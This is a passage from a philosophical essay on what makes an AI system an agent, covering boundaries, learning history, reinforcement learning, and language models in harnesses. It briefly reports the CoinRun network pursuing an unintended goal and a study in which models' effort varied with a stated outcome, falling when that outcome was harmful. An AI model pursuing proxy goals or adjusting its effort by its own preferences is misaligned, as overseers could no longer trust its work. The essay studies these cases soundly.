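A further objection is that something must already be an agent before anyone can choose a frame. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats Barandiaran and colleagues' warning that if an outside agent has to define a system's boundary, an infinite regress follows. This is a serious problem for the claim that observers make things into agents, but not for the claim that observers need a frame to judge whether something is an agent, because a judgement can require an observer even if the fact it concerns does not. Abel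 and colleagues make both claims. They write in their abstract that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame, but their main argument is that the agency of any system is itself relative. Their evidence mostly concerns how observers judge agency, so it supports the claim about measurement better.

### Frames and environments are different things

Agency can depend on a frame without depending on the environment, and vice versa.

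The result of Biehl and Virgo's test depends on what we count as part of the machine and which decision problems we allow, but not on the machine's surroundings. Similarly, whether the thermostat with two wires adapts depends on what we count as its policy, and we can revise that choice without changing its boundary, its wiring or the room.

Franklin and Graesser's robot in the dark shows the reverse. They apply the same definition to the same robot, but it stops counting as an agent when the light is turned off. A reader could believe that theirs is the only correct frame and still think that agency depends on the environment.

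In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) keep the boundary fixed and study how an agent depends on its environment. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. For example, if a reader always folds the corner of a page when she stops, she can infer from a folded page that she has seen it unfolded. They prove that any history containing an artifact has at least one observation that can be removed without losing information about what comes next, so the agent has less to remember.

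Martin and colleagues also trained simple learning programs to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable numbers for each action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than a program with 64 that could not. The researchers had put this path there, so it was more like a signpost than a memory. But they also found evidence of the effect when the program left the path itself as it moved around.

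A record can therefore serve as memory without being part of the agent. We can treat a language model's memory file as part of the environment and still say that the model relies on it, in the sense that the model needs less internal memory when the file is available.

### Two proposals for drawing the line

Barack and Jaegle propose a test for finding which system has a given disposition. They use "fink" broadly, for anything that stops a disposition from showing. An autofink would be a system that, without outside interference, stops its own disposition from showing. They argue that autofinks are impossible. If a system does not do something in the conditions in which it supposedly would, and nothing has been added to it or taken away, either it lacks the disposition or we have drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

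Barack and Jaegle's simplest example is a battery, a wire and a socket. If someone screws in a bulb, it lights up, which it would not do with only one or two of the three parts. The disposition to light bulbs therefore belongs to all three together. For the same reason, Barack and Jaegle count the notebook in their Manhattan example as part of the system that finds the museum.

The test can count too much as part of a system. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle therefore add a specificity condition, which excludes anything needed for many different types of task. A navigator needs oxygen, but also needs it to play tennis or do mathematics, so oxygen is not part of the system that navigates. They do not claim the two conditions settle every case.

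By this test, the disposition to play the piano belongs to a pianist and a piano together. The test therefore identifies what a specific ability requires, not what a general ability requires. It also concerns intelligence, and Barack and Jaegle assume we already know which thing is the agent.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose assessing four things together:

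S = (M, H, E, U)

M is the model, H is the harness, and E is the environment, including the actions it allows and their consequences. U is the user or institution that gives the system its task and the authority to carry it out. Other people whom the system affects are outside S. Zhu and Cai list memory as part of the harness, so the memory file is outside the model but inside the system. If a developer deletes the file, later results come from a different configured system, even if the weights are the same.

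Barack and Jaegle discuss notebooks and not memory files, but we can work out what their two conditions imply.

| Memory file | Barack and Jaegle's conditions | Zhu and Cai's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the current task requires | Part of the system | Part of the harness |
| The same notes during an unrelated task | Not part of the system | Part of the harness |
| A file that every task requires | Not part of the system, unless it is already part of the agent | Part of the harness |
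| A shared file that office staff also edit | Part of the system if this task requires it | Harness or environment |

The third case is a problem for the specificity condition. The more a model relies on its file for everything it does, the more the file resembles oxygen, and the stronger the reason to exclude it. Clark and Chalmers would draw the opposite conclusion, since they count the notebook as part of Otto partly because he uses it constantly. Barack and Jaegle could reply that such a file belongs to the agent they assume at the start, but then we cannot use their test to determine where that agent ends.

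Zhu and Cai's proposal gives a clearer answer in most cases and is easier to use when reporting results. But they label the parts of a system without saying which of them make up the agent. They do call agency a property of the model, harness and environment together. If so, agency depends on the environment by definition. Their main reason for assessing the parts together is that changing the harness can change a model's results, and someone who thinks the model alone is the agent could accept this.

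Zhu and Cai distinguish a lasting memory from lasting permission to act, a difference that the boundary leaves out. For example, a note that Vale is cheaper and a password for the office's account with Vale could be two lines in the same file. Both would be on the same side of any boundary around the file, but only the password lets the system place an order.

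## Whether the environment that shaped a system counts

Two systems could have the same internal structure and surroundings today but different pasts. For example, engineers might have designed one thermostat, while an identical one came together by accident in a scrapyard. Few people would deny that agency depends causally on a system's past. The claim that this dependence is constitutive, meaning that having a certain kind of past is part of what it is to be an agent, is more controversial because it implies that one of two identical systems could be an agent while the other was not.

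### Swampman

In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, creating a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks just as Davidson would. But he has no evolutionary history and no past experiences to have learned from.

Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, sets out the case for treating Swampman like anyone else, although he rejects it in the end. It would be odd to deny that Swampman can tell the water around him is wet, or that this helps explain why he wades to the dry bank. Attributing beliefs and desires to him would predict his movements as well as it would predict Davidson's. Kenton and colleagues would also have to call him an agent from the start, because he would take another route if he learned that quicksand was in the way.

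Other philosophers think that a system's past determines what counts as success or failure for it. On this view, a heart that stops pumping has failed because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that extend this idea to thoughts, on which what a thought is about depends on functions. If functions come from evolution or learning, and if agents must have beliefs, Swampman is not an agent when he first appears.

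*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, an essay written from an AI safety perspective, compares Swampman to a cloud of gas whose particles happen to spell "1+1=2". If present structure is enough for meaning, the particles express a truth. The essay treats this as an unwelcome consequence that one can choose to accept. But the gas disperses immediately, while Swampman goes on responding sensibly to whatever happens. One can therefore exclude the gas by requiring a system to keep working as conditions change, without mentioning its past.

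The essay also points out that Swampman's brain would start improving his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so even if he needs a history to be an agent, he may soon have one.

### Dretske on learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought can come to govern behaviour only through learning. Butlin (2022) breaks Dretske's account into three conditions in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. An internal state of the system must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation.

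The philosopher Stephen Stich illustrates the idea with a rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. Some state of the rat's visual system indicates that the light is on, but at first this state has nothing to do with pressing the bar. Conditioning connects the state to bar pressing because the state indicates the light. For Dretske, the state now has the function of indicating the light, which makes it a simple belief.

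Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. In his example, moving a computer's mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes. If a rat presses a bar when a light comes on, the light is the triggering cause of the rat's movement. The rat's earlier experience with the light and food is a structuring cause, because it explains why the light makes the rat press the bar instead of doing something else.

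Neither a thermostat nor the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer, is an agent by this standard. Each has an internal state that tracks its environment and causes an output, but neither learned the connection. Dennett objected in 1991 that Dretske had not explained why evolution or design could not play the same role as learning. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from what its designers knew, though he admits there is more to say.

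In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that agents must control what they do, that control requires an agent to own the mechanism behind its actions, and that a system comes to own such a mechanism only by learning. In his view, people are not agents at birth. His main example is a program that has to block an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and learns this from rewards for successful blocks. As it learns, Räz says, its designers hand control over to it.

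The claim about ownership is the weak step in the argument. A spider that has never seen a web spins one by instinct, and that instinct seems as much the spider's own as anything it learns later. The designers of a learning program also keep a good deal of control, because they choose what to reward.

Dretske concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and whatever comes from learning is not artificial. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) answers that engineers could build a state into a machine and let it acquire its meaning later. The state and its meaning would then have different origins.

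### Two ways to train a network

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too permissive. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Its developers trained it by supervised learning, in which a system receives an input, produces an output and is given the correct answer. AlexNet assigned a probability to each category, and the training procedure adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. After enough images, some pattern of activity inside the network correlated with pictures of pandas and led to the output "panda". Training preserved this link because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, although few people would call it an agent.

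In reinforcement learning, the system receives a numerical reward instead of the correct answer, and its output affects which input comes next. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the score as its reward.

An invented game shows how this works. A player can press a button, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or pick up a key, which earns nothing. A player who has the key can then open a chest for 10 points. The learning method that DQN uses keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

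*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*).

Here *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and each update corrects half of the error. In its first game, the system happens to pick up the key and open the chest. The estimate for the key stays at 0, because picking it up earned no points and the estimate for the chest was still 0 at that time. The estimate for the chest then rises to 5. In the second game, picking up the key leads to a situation with an estimated value of 5, so the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the button can never exceed 1, so the system now ranks the key above the button, even though picking up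 the key has never earned a point.

A system trained by supervised learning could also learn to pick up the key, but only if someone who already knew this was the right move supplied it as the answer.

### Butlin's argument

Butlin uses this difference to argue that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. His argument has the following steps:

1. An agent produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, because it has learned to.
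2. This is not enough, because AlexNet does it and is not an agent.
3. An agent must also behave instrumentally, which means that it produces outputs because they contribute to success over a series of interactions.
4. It must have come to do so through a process of learning that is itself sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and rewards.
5. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to these effects, while supervised learning compares each output with the correct answer and ignores what comes next.
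6. So systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, and systems trained by supervised learning are not.

Butlin also applies his conditions to less typical systems.

| System | Has it learned? | Does it use the effects of its outputs on later inputs? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| Program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Yes | No, because its choices do not change its situation | No |
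| Program that plans with a model its programmer supplied | No | Yes | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The slot machine example shows how far Butlin departs from Räz. If the attacker's next arrow does not depend on whether the program blocked the last one, Räz's program is in much the same position as the slot machine player, and Butlin would not count it as an agent.

Butlin's verdict on planning is the hardest to accept. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations using rules a programmer wrote plainly chooses moves for what they lead to. Butlin says it is not an agent, because it has learned nothing and so has little autonomy. Someone who does not already share Dretske's view of learning has little reason to agree.

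Butlin links his conditions to the idea that agents have goals. Training can give functions to the parts of AlexNet, just as evolution gave one to the heart, since the parts persist because of what they do. But having a function isn't enough for having goals, because a heart has a function and no goals. A reinforcement learner uses information about what followed its earlier outputs to change its later ones, so we can explain a whole sequence of outputs by the reward that the sequence tends to bring. Butlin thinks that when this kind of explanation applies, the system as a whole has a goal.

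*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) concludes that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". In the game with the chest, DQN would have only a high number attached to the key. A system that searches ahead would have learned that the key leads to the chest and the chest to 10 points, and would compare this sequence with pressing the button. That is closer to Davidson's idea that people act on their beliefs and desires.

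### Thermostats, designers and frozen policies

Developers often stop a system's learning once it performs well enough, which leaves it with a "frozen" policy. Butlin thinks a frozen reinforcement learner is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not, because a frozen policy generally does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

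For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat by itself is an agent, but they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as one. This larger system adapts, because the designers would probably have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. Similarly, if the chest in the game took away 10 points, a new round of training would produce a network that pressed the button. The training process is therefore an agent, although the frozen network it produces is not.

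Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. But they would judge the designed thermostat and the one from the scrapyard the same way, since neither adapts by itself. The past matters to them only when they extend the system's boundary back in time to include the designers.

Once the boundary can move backwards, it is unclear where it should stop. The designers know how to build thermostats because somebody taught them, and they have purposes at all because of evolution. The goal of a creation process may also differ from the goal of its product. In CoinRun, for example, the training process rewarded getting the coin, but the finished network headed for the end of the level instead.

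On Butlin's account, a network's goal is whatever reward its training promoted, so the CoinRun network was still pursuing reward when it ran past the coin, but doing so badly. Langosco and colleagues found it more natural to say that the network was competently pursuing something else. Their description is more useful for predicting where the network will go next, while Butlin's explains in what sense it has gone wrong.

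In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise the habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task instead of as adaptation. Freezing a policy makes sense only if the solution has been found and the task will stay the same.

### A policy copied from a reinforcement learner

Butlin considers recording everything a reinforcement learner does and using the recordings to train a second network by supervised learning. The copy could pick up the key and open the chest exactly as the original does. Unlike Swampman, such a copy is something engineers can make.

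Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. He accepts that, in a sense, it takes the key because the key leads to the chest, since this is why the original took it. But the copy's training never used that fact. It only compared the copy's moves with the recorded ones, and would have taught the copy to discard the key if the original had done so.

Kenton and colleagues' definition treats the original and the copy alike if we consider each frozen network alone. The two differ once we include how they were made. Suppose the chest starts taking away 10 points, and everyone involved knows it.

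| System considered | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|
| Original network, frozen | No |
| Original network with its training | Yes |
| Copy, frozen | No |
| Copy with its training on the old recordings | No |
| Copy with its training and new recordings of the retrained original | Yes |

However, if someone altered the old recordings, training on them would produce a different copy. By the adaptation test, this training process aims to match the recordings, not to score points. By the same reasoning, AlexNet together with its training is an agent that aims for correct labels, just as Kenton and colleagues count a critic that only predicts rewards as an agent. Butlin would disagree, because AlexNet's outputs do not affect the inputs it receives next.

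Another kind of copy causes trouble for Butlin. When a company deploys a trained network, it usually copies the file of weights onto many computers. Butlin says his claims concern particular implementations, and none of the copies on these computers has learned anything. It would be strange if only the machine used in training ran an agent, so he should say that a copied file inherits the original's history. But suppose the supervised copy happened to end up with exactly the original's weights. Two computers could then run identical files, and only one would be running an agent. Butlin's view commits him to this, because he holds that agency depends on history and not just on current dispositions. He also thinks that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

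### A language model trained in two stages

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. This closely resembles supervised learning, because the text supplies the correct answer and the model's guess does not affect which text it sees next. Butlin therefore denies that a model with only this training is an agent. When people use such a model, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it had no opportunity during training to learn to exploit this.

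Many developers then apply reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions an early example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3 by rewarding replies that people judged to be good. Whether this satisfies his conditions depends on what counts as one output. If each word is an output, it becomes part of the next input, and the reward arrives at the end of the reply. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, which credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so he should accept this too. If the whole reply is one output, the model answers a prompt, receives a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt, much like the program with the slot machines. Butlin takes the second approach to translation systems, counting each whole sentence as one output.

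The difficulty disappears when developers reward a model for completing long tasks with tools, because its outputs then affect later inputs however we count them.

Even so, the model's prediction training still explains much of what it does. Butlin says that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning comes to explain more of their outputs, and we can extend this to individual outputs. Suppose a model checks its code before submitting it because reinforcement learning rewarded the results of checking. The checking is an action, while the model's correct spelling may come from its prediction training. But another model could learn the same habit by predicting text written by careful programmers. Butlin would have to say that this second model was not acting when it checked its code, though nobody could tell the two models apart by watching them work.

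On Kenton and colleagues' account, both stages of training are adaptive. The first stage would produce a different model if the text were different, and the second stage would do so if the rewards were different. The finished model has fixed weights, so by itself it counts as an agent only if it can adjust to new conditions within a session.

### Does the past matter once the structure is there?

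The obvious objection to all historical accounts is that a system's current behaviour depends only on its current structure and surroundings. Dretske raised a version of this worry himself, in a passage that *It Is What You Think* quotes. He wrote that the fact that his states are beliefs and desires might be as irrelevant to what he does as a brick's being made in Hoboken is to why it broke a window.

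His distinction between causes gives a partial answer. The rat's past explains why the light makes it press the bar. But *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that this explains only why a type of state causes a type of movement. Critics wanted to know what the belief contributes each time the rat presses the bar. A rat that formed by accident with the same connections would press it just as reliably.

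The philosopher Peter Schulte turned this into an argument about what representation is. The molecular structure of water explains how water behaves, which is a good reason to say that water is H₂O. A history of selection cannot similarly explain how mental states behave, because Swampman's states would behave like ours without such a history.

Papineau replies that the nature of a kind has to explain why certain features keep occurring together, not how they arise in each case. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have acute senses, large mouths and the ability to swoop because selection for catching flying insects shaped each of them separately, not because they share an internal ingredient. Papineau thinks the same is true of animals that represent their surroundings. They can typically recognise a thing in varying conditions and adjust their responses by learning, because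 selection repeatedly favoured animals that fitted their behaviour to their circumstances.

This reply depends on Swampman being imaginary. Papineau admits that if there were many such creatures, representing systems would not all share a history of selection. That admission matters more for machines than for animals, because programs that plan with rules they were given and networks that imitate other networks are real, and they have many of the features of agents without the history that Butlin requires. They are not quite swamp creatures, because design and copying explain why they have those features, but they make it doubtful that all systems with those features share one kind of history.

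One can also accept Papineau's approach to kinds without his emphasis on the past. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways, because this ability explains the other features of agents. Whether a system has this ability depends only on what it can do now, so Swampman would be an agent as soon as he could compare wading to the bank with staying where he was.

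The objection is right that once we know everything about a system's structure and surroundings, its past adds nothing to what we can predict. But we may still need the past to say what the system is supposed to do, if it is supposed to do anything. We also rarely know everything about a large network's structure. Its developers cannot simply read its goals from billions of weights, but they know what they rewarded. This gives them some evidence of how the network will behave, though the CoinRun network shows that such evidence can mislead.

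## Language models in different surroundings

Developers can change almost everything around a language model without changing its weights. If two deployments of the same weights behave differently, the difference must come from chance or from their surroundings. Butlin judges whether a model is an agent by how its developers trained it, and so would reach the same verdict wherever it runs, but other theorists may have to reach different verdicts for different deployments.

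### Four arrangements of the same weights

Suppose the sign-up form on a website has stopped working. In the simplest arrangement, someone gives a language model the first half of a report about the fault and the model completes it, perhaps with a plausible account of how an engineer fixed the form. In a chat, a developer describes the fault, tries the model's suggestions and reports the results. In a loop with tools and memory, a harness lets the model open the files, edit the code, test the form and keep notes until the form works. In a team, one copy of the model acts as manager, assigning the form to a second copy and the database behind it to a third.

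Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that the loop turns a model into an agent. Ordinary automation also runs for long periods without help, but it follows rules that a developer wrote in advance, such as starting another server whenever too few are running. A model in a loop receives a goal in ordinary language and works out a course of action that nobody wrote beforehand, even though its weights stay fixed.

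*Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) expresses this in a formula for how a model with a memory chooses an action *a*:

*a* ~ Π_θ(*x*, *M*)

Here θ stands for the weights, *x* for the prompt and *M* for a memory of earlier attempts, which the harness updates after each attempt. The weights never change, but the model may act differently on the next attempt because *M* has changed. Whether the system has learned anything therefore depends on whether *M* is inside its boundary.

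### Published arguments against calling them agents

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions of individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry to ChatGPT. They argue that it lacks individuality because it depends on people to create and maintain it. It is hard even to say which part of it could be the individual, because the text changes with every request, the network only transforms whatever text arrives, and the hardware works the same way whatever it is processing.

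In their view, ChatGPT lacks normativity because nothing it does puts its own existence at risk, and because its developers decided what would count as an error during training. They add that a model can often find a mistake in its answer if asked to look, but does not notice it otherwise.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a more qualified verdict on asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to prompts, but it reads its own output as it writes, and a harness can extend this. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. They consider adding memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation with other agents. These additions make the model more of a source of its own activity, but it still neither sustains itself nor has norms of its own, so they conclude that it is not an agent. They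 prefer to call it an automaton that can converse, or a "library-that-talks".

Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They describe ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games without instructions, as easy for people and hard for models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model has since needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Models working in loops also notice many of their own failures without a person pointing them out.

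Barandiaran and Almendros's main argument doesn't depend on how well models perform. A model that repairs a sign-up form does nothing to keep itself in existence, however skilfully it works. One that had to earn the money for its own servers would come closer to meeting their conditions for agency, because its actions would affect whether it kept running. They also accept that language models fit well into an older tradition that identifies the mind with information processing. Their conclusion depends on how well they can justify their conditions.

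Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more optimistic. They discuss Coscientist, a 2023 system in which GPT-4 planned and ran chemistry experiments using four modules: a web search, a search of technical documents, a program for running code and a connection to laboratory equipment. They think it is more like a tool than an agent because it could not add modules and its memory did not outlast the experiment. They suggest giving such a system a lasting memory, like that of the characters in the simulated town, and the ability to write new modules or use old ones in new ways. It would also need a "seed memory", a short text that gives it a role and some initial goals. They argue that a system like this "can and should be considered as a potential realization of agency".

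Developers have now built most of these parts. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it execute code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what it observed. This looks like an adaptive repertoire in van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's sense. Many harnesses also keep memories from one session to the next. It remains disputed whether such a system forms new goals or only new means to the goal it was given.

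Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that even a basic agent must interact with its environment, act without constant direction and change its behaviour through experience. They think a bacterium does all this but current AI systems do not, because these systems pursue objectives that people set in advance, respond mechanically to prompts and cannot learn in real time from what happens to them.

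The last two reasons no longer hold for a model in a loop with memory. A harness can start the model on a schedule, and the model can use the result of one command to choose the next and record what it learned. The point about objectives is still correct in a sense, since the goal usually comes from a user, but a bacterium did not choose to pursue survival either. Formosa and colleagues could reply that survival benefits the bacterium, while a working sign-up form does nothing for the model. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend on Barandiaran and Almendros's idea that an agent's goals must matter to its own continued existence.

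Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, in the course of social life, and they reject the search for agency inside a model. In some languages, such as Samoan, a speaker can use grammar to mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", so anthropologists can observe whom speakers treat as an agent and when. Timaite and Castelle also cite a 2024 study in which some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as agent-like and others did not. They want researchers to ask under what conditions people begin to treat AI systems as agents and hold them accountable. They warn that companies may benefit from the label "agent" because it can shift blame from a developer to a product.

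This argument does not rely on anything models cannot do, so no advance in AI could make it obsolete. But disagreement about chatbots does not show that there is nothing to be right or wrong about. People once disagreed about whether whales were fish, and that question had a right answer. Timaite and Castelle give a good reason not to treat the public's willingness to call something an agent as evidence that it is one. Their questions about blame are worth asking whichever theory of agency is correct.

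### How the four views apply

The table combines published verdicts with verdicts inferred from each view's definition. The view that agency depends on an environment has two rows because its supporters set very different standards.

| View | Completing one text | Chatting | Loop with tools and memory | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation to an environment: Franklin and Graesser | No (inferred): it stops after each text and relies on others for input | No (inferred): the user supplies its input and acts on its output | Yes (inferred): it changes files and reads the results over time | Yes (inferred): the other copies belong to the environment it senses and affects |
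| Relation to an environment: van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | No (published): it has no history of its own | No (published): people prescribe what it learns | Not yet (published, about Coscientist): no lasting memory or new tools | Arguably, within a simulation (published): memories and encounters change its plans |
| The system's own organisation: Barandiaran and Almendros | No (published): it only reacts | No (published): it does not sustain itself or set its own norms | No (published): tools and memory add activity but not self-maintenance | No (published): cooperation doesn't add it either |
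| Best explanation of behaviour: Dennett | Doubtful (inferred): what it seems to want changes with the text | Yes, to a degree (inferred): assuming that it tries to help predicts many replies | Yes (inferred): its goal predicts steps that would be hard to list in advance | Yes (inferred) for each copy, and perhaps for the whole team |
| Adaptation: Kenton and colleagues | No (inferred): its text has no consequences it could take into account | Sometimes (inferred): it may change its advice if the user reports a different result | Yes, if it changes its approach when its commands have new effects (inferred) | The same for each copy (inferred); the team needs its own test |

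Some of the inferred verdicts depend on choices that the definitions leave open, such as what counts as the environment. A model that completes a text reads each word it has just written, so if we treat the text as its environment, the model is in a feedback loop until the text ends. Franklin and Graesser would probably still deny that it is an agent, because it then stops until someone runs it again, like a payroll program.

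The first entry in Dennett's row is "doubtful" because a bare model may continue a salesman's letter persuasively and a monk's diary humbly. We could attribute new desires to it each time, but we would predict its output about as well by expecting whatever usually follows such a text. In a chat, further training has given the model a more stable character, so attributing the same aims to it helps us predict what it will write across many conversations.

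A model's weights determine what it will do after every possible series of inputs, so in one sense its policy never changes. But it can still adapt during a session, as the thermostat with two wires does.

### Simon's ant

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant keeps turning to avoid pebbles and steep slopes, so its path is irregular and hard to describe. Simon argued that the complexity lies in the surface of the beach, not in the ant. He suspected that much of the complexity of human behaviour likewise reflects people's environments.

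A language model in a loop may resemble Simon's ant. Suppose it takes 200 commands to repair the sign-up form. The record of its work could look like an elaborate plan even if each command was a response to the latest error message. The model might have created a file that one message reported missing, then corrected a setting that the next message reported as incorrect. Each command might have needed little more than the latest message, with the website's software determining the order. The model could still have a goal, as the ant does in trying to get home, but we can't infer a complicated plan from a complicated path.

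Tests that change the harness show how much of a model's success can depend on its surroundings. In ARC Prize's standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, the model chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. An adapted version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in the adapted one. At low effort, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%.

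Strands Agents, which develops harness software, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% without it. If both scores are for the same games, the harness more than tripled the model's score.

One explanation is that the standard harness masks an ability that the model already has. The adapted harness gives GPT-6 Astra no information about the games and only lets it keep more of its own work, much as a lamp lets a robot see without showing it where to put things. People who see agency as a relation to an environment can instead say that the model and harness together have an ability that the model alone lacks. Zhu and Cai give the example of SWE-agent, a coding system whose results depended on the commands and feedback its developers provided as well as the model's weights.

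The scores fit both explanations because they measure how well a model plays in a given harness, not whether playing well makes something an agent. Franklin and Graesser could count a poor player as an agent, while Barandiaran and Almendros would not count even a perfect player as one.

### When actions stop having the same effects

Researchers can learn more about the ant on the beach by changing its surroundings. If they put a pebble in its way and it finds another route home, this is some evidence that it was trying to get home and not just repeating a series of turns. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models. A model that repeats a command after an error is following a fixed policy, while one that works out the kind of error and tries something else is adapting. To count as adaptation, the change has to happen within a single session, without new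 training.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, in a grid with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to collect a key first. It did so in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model collected the key in only 17% of runs.

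The model therefore mostly took the key because it was useful, but it also showed some preference for the key when it was useless. In the version without a door, 75% of the model's inefficient moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

Psychologists use a related test to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then makes the food worthless to it, for example by letting it eat its fill. A rat that was pressing the lever to get the food should then stop, while one that was pressing out of habit should continue. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes versions of this test for AI agents, but warns that behaviour alone rules out few explanations because such simple tasks can be solved in many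 ways. The key test has the same limitation, since a program with the single instruction "fetch the key if there is a door" would get a perfect result in both versions of the grid.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained small programs, known as probes, to recover information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, as well as plans for several steps. The model's moves broadly agreed with the map. These findings matter to people who think agency requires the right internal organisation. However, a probe can find information that the model does not use, so the map's presence is only part of the evidence they would want.

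In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied adaptation in more realistic work, where models solved computing tasks by typing commands. The researchers used software to find a condition that a successful solution relied on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder, and then changed it. They left the instructions and scoring unchanged and did not tell the models about the change. They kept a changed task only if the old solution failed and a new one worked.

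All seven models did worse on the changed tasks. On the largest set, of 140 task pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 97.0% of the original tasks and 74.5% of the changed ones. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 78.6% to 29.4%. Good results on the original tasks did not guarantee adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks (94.5% to 89.4%) but worse on the changed ones (61.9% to 74.2%). GPT-5.5's result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers kept only changed tasks that it had solved at least once.

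The models often saw evidence of the change but did not work out what had caused it. The weaker ones tended to repeat approaches that had failed and then give up. When the researchers described the change in the instructions, but not how to deal with it, the models regained a substantial part of the lost performance. This version is closer to Kenton and colleagues' test, which assumes that the system knows about the change. A model that fails only when it is not warned may be an agent that has not understood its situation.

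### Preferences that don't affect effort

An experimenter can also keep the task the same and change what success leads to. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Each model chose consistently enough for the researchers to rank the outcomes and predict its other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

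They then asked the models to write essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. In the prompts, they told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other language models compared pairs of texts without knowing which prompt had produced each text.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the version named first |
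|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make an effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

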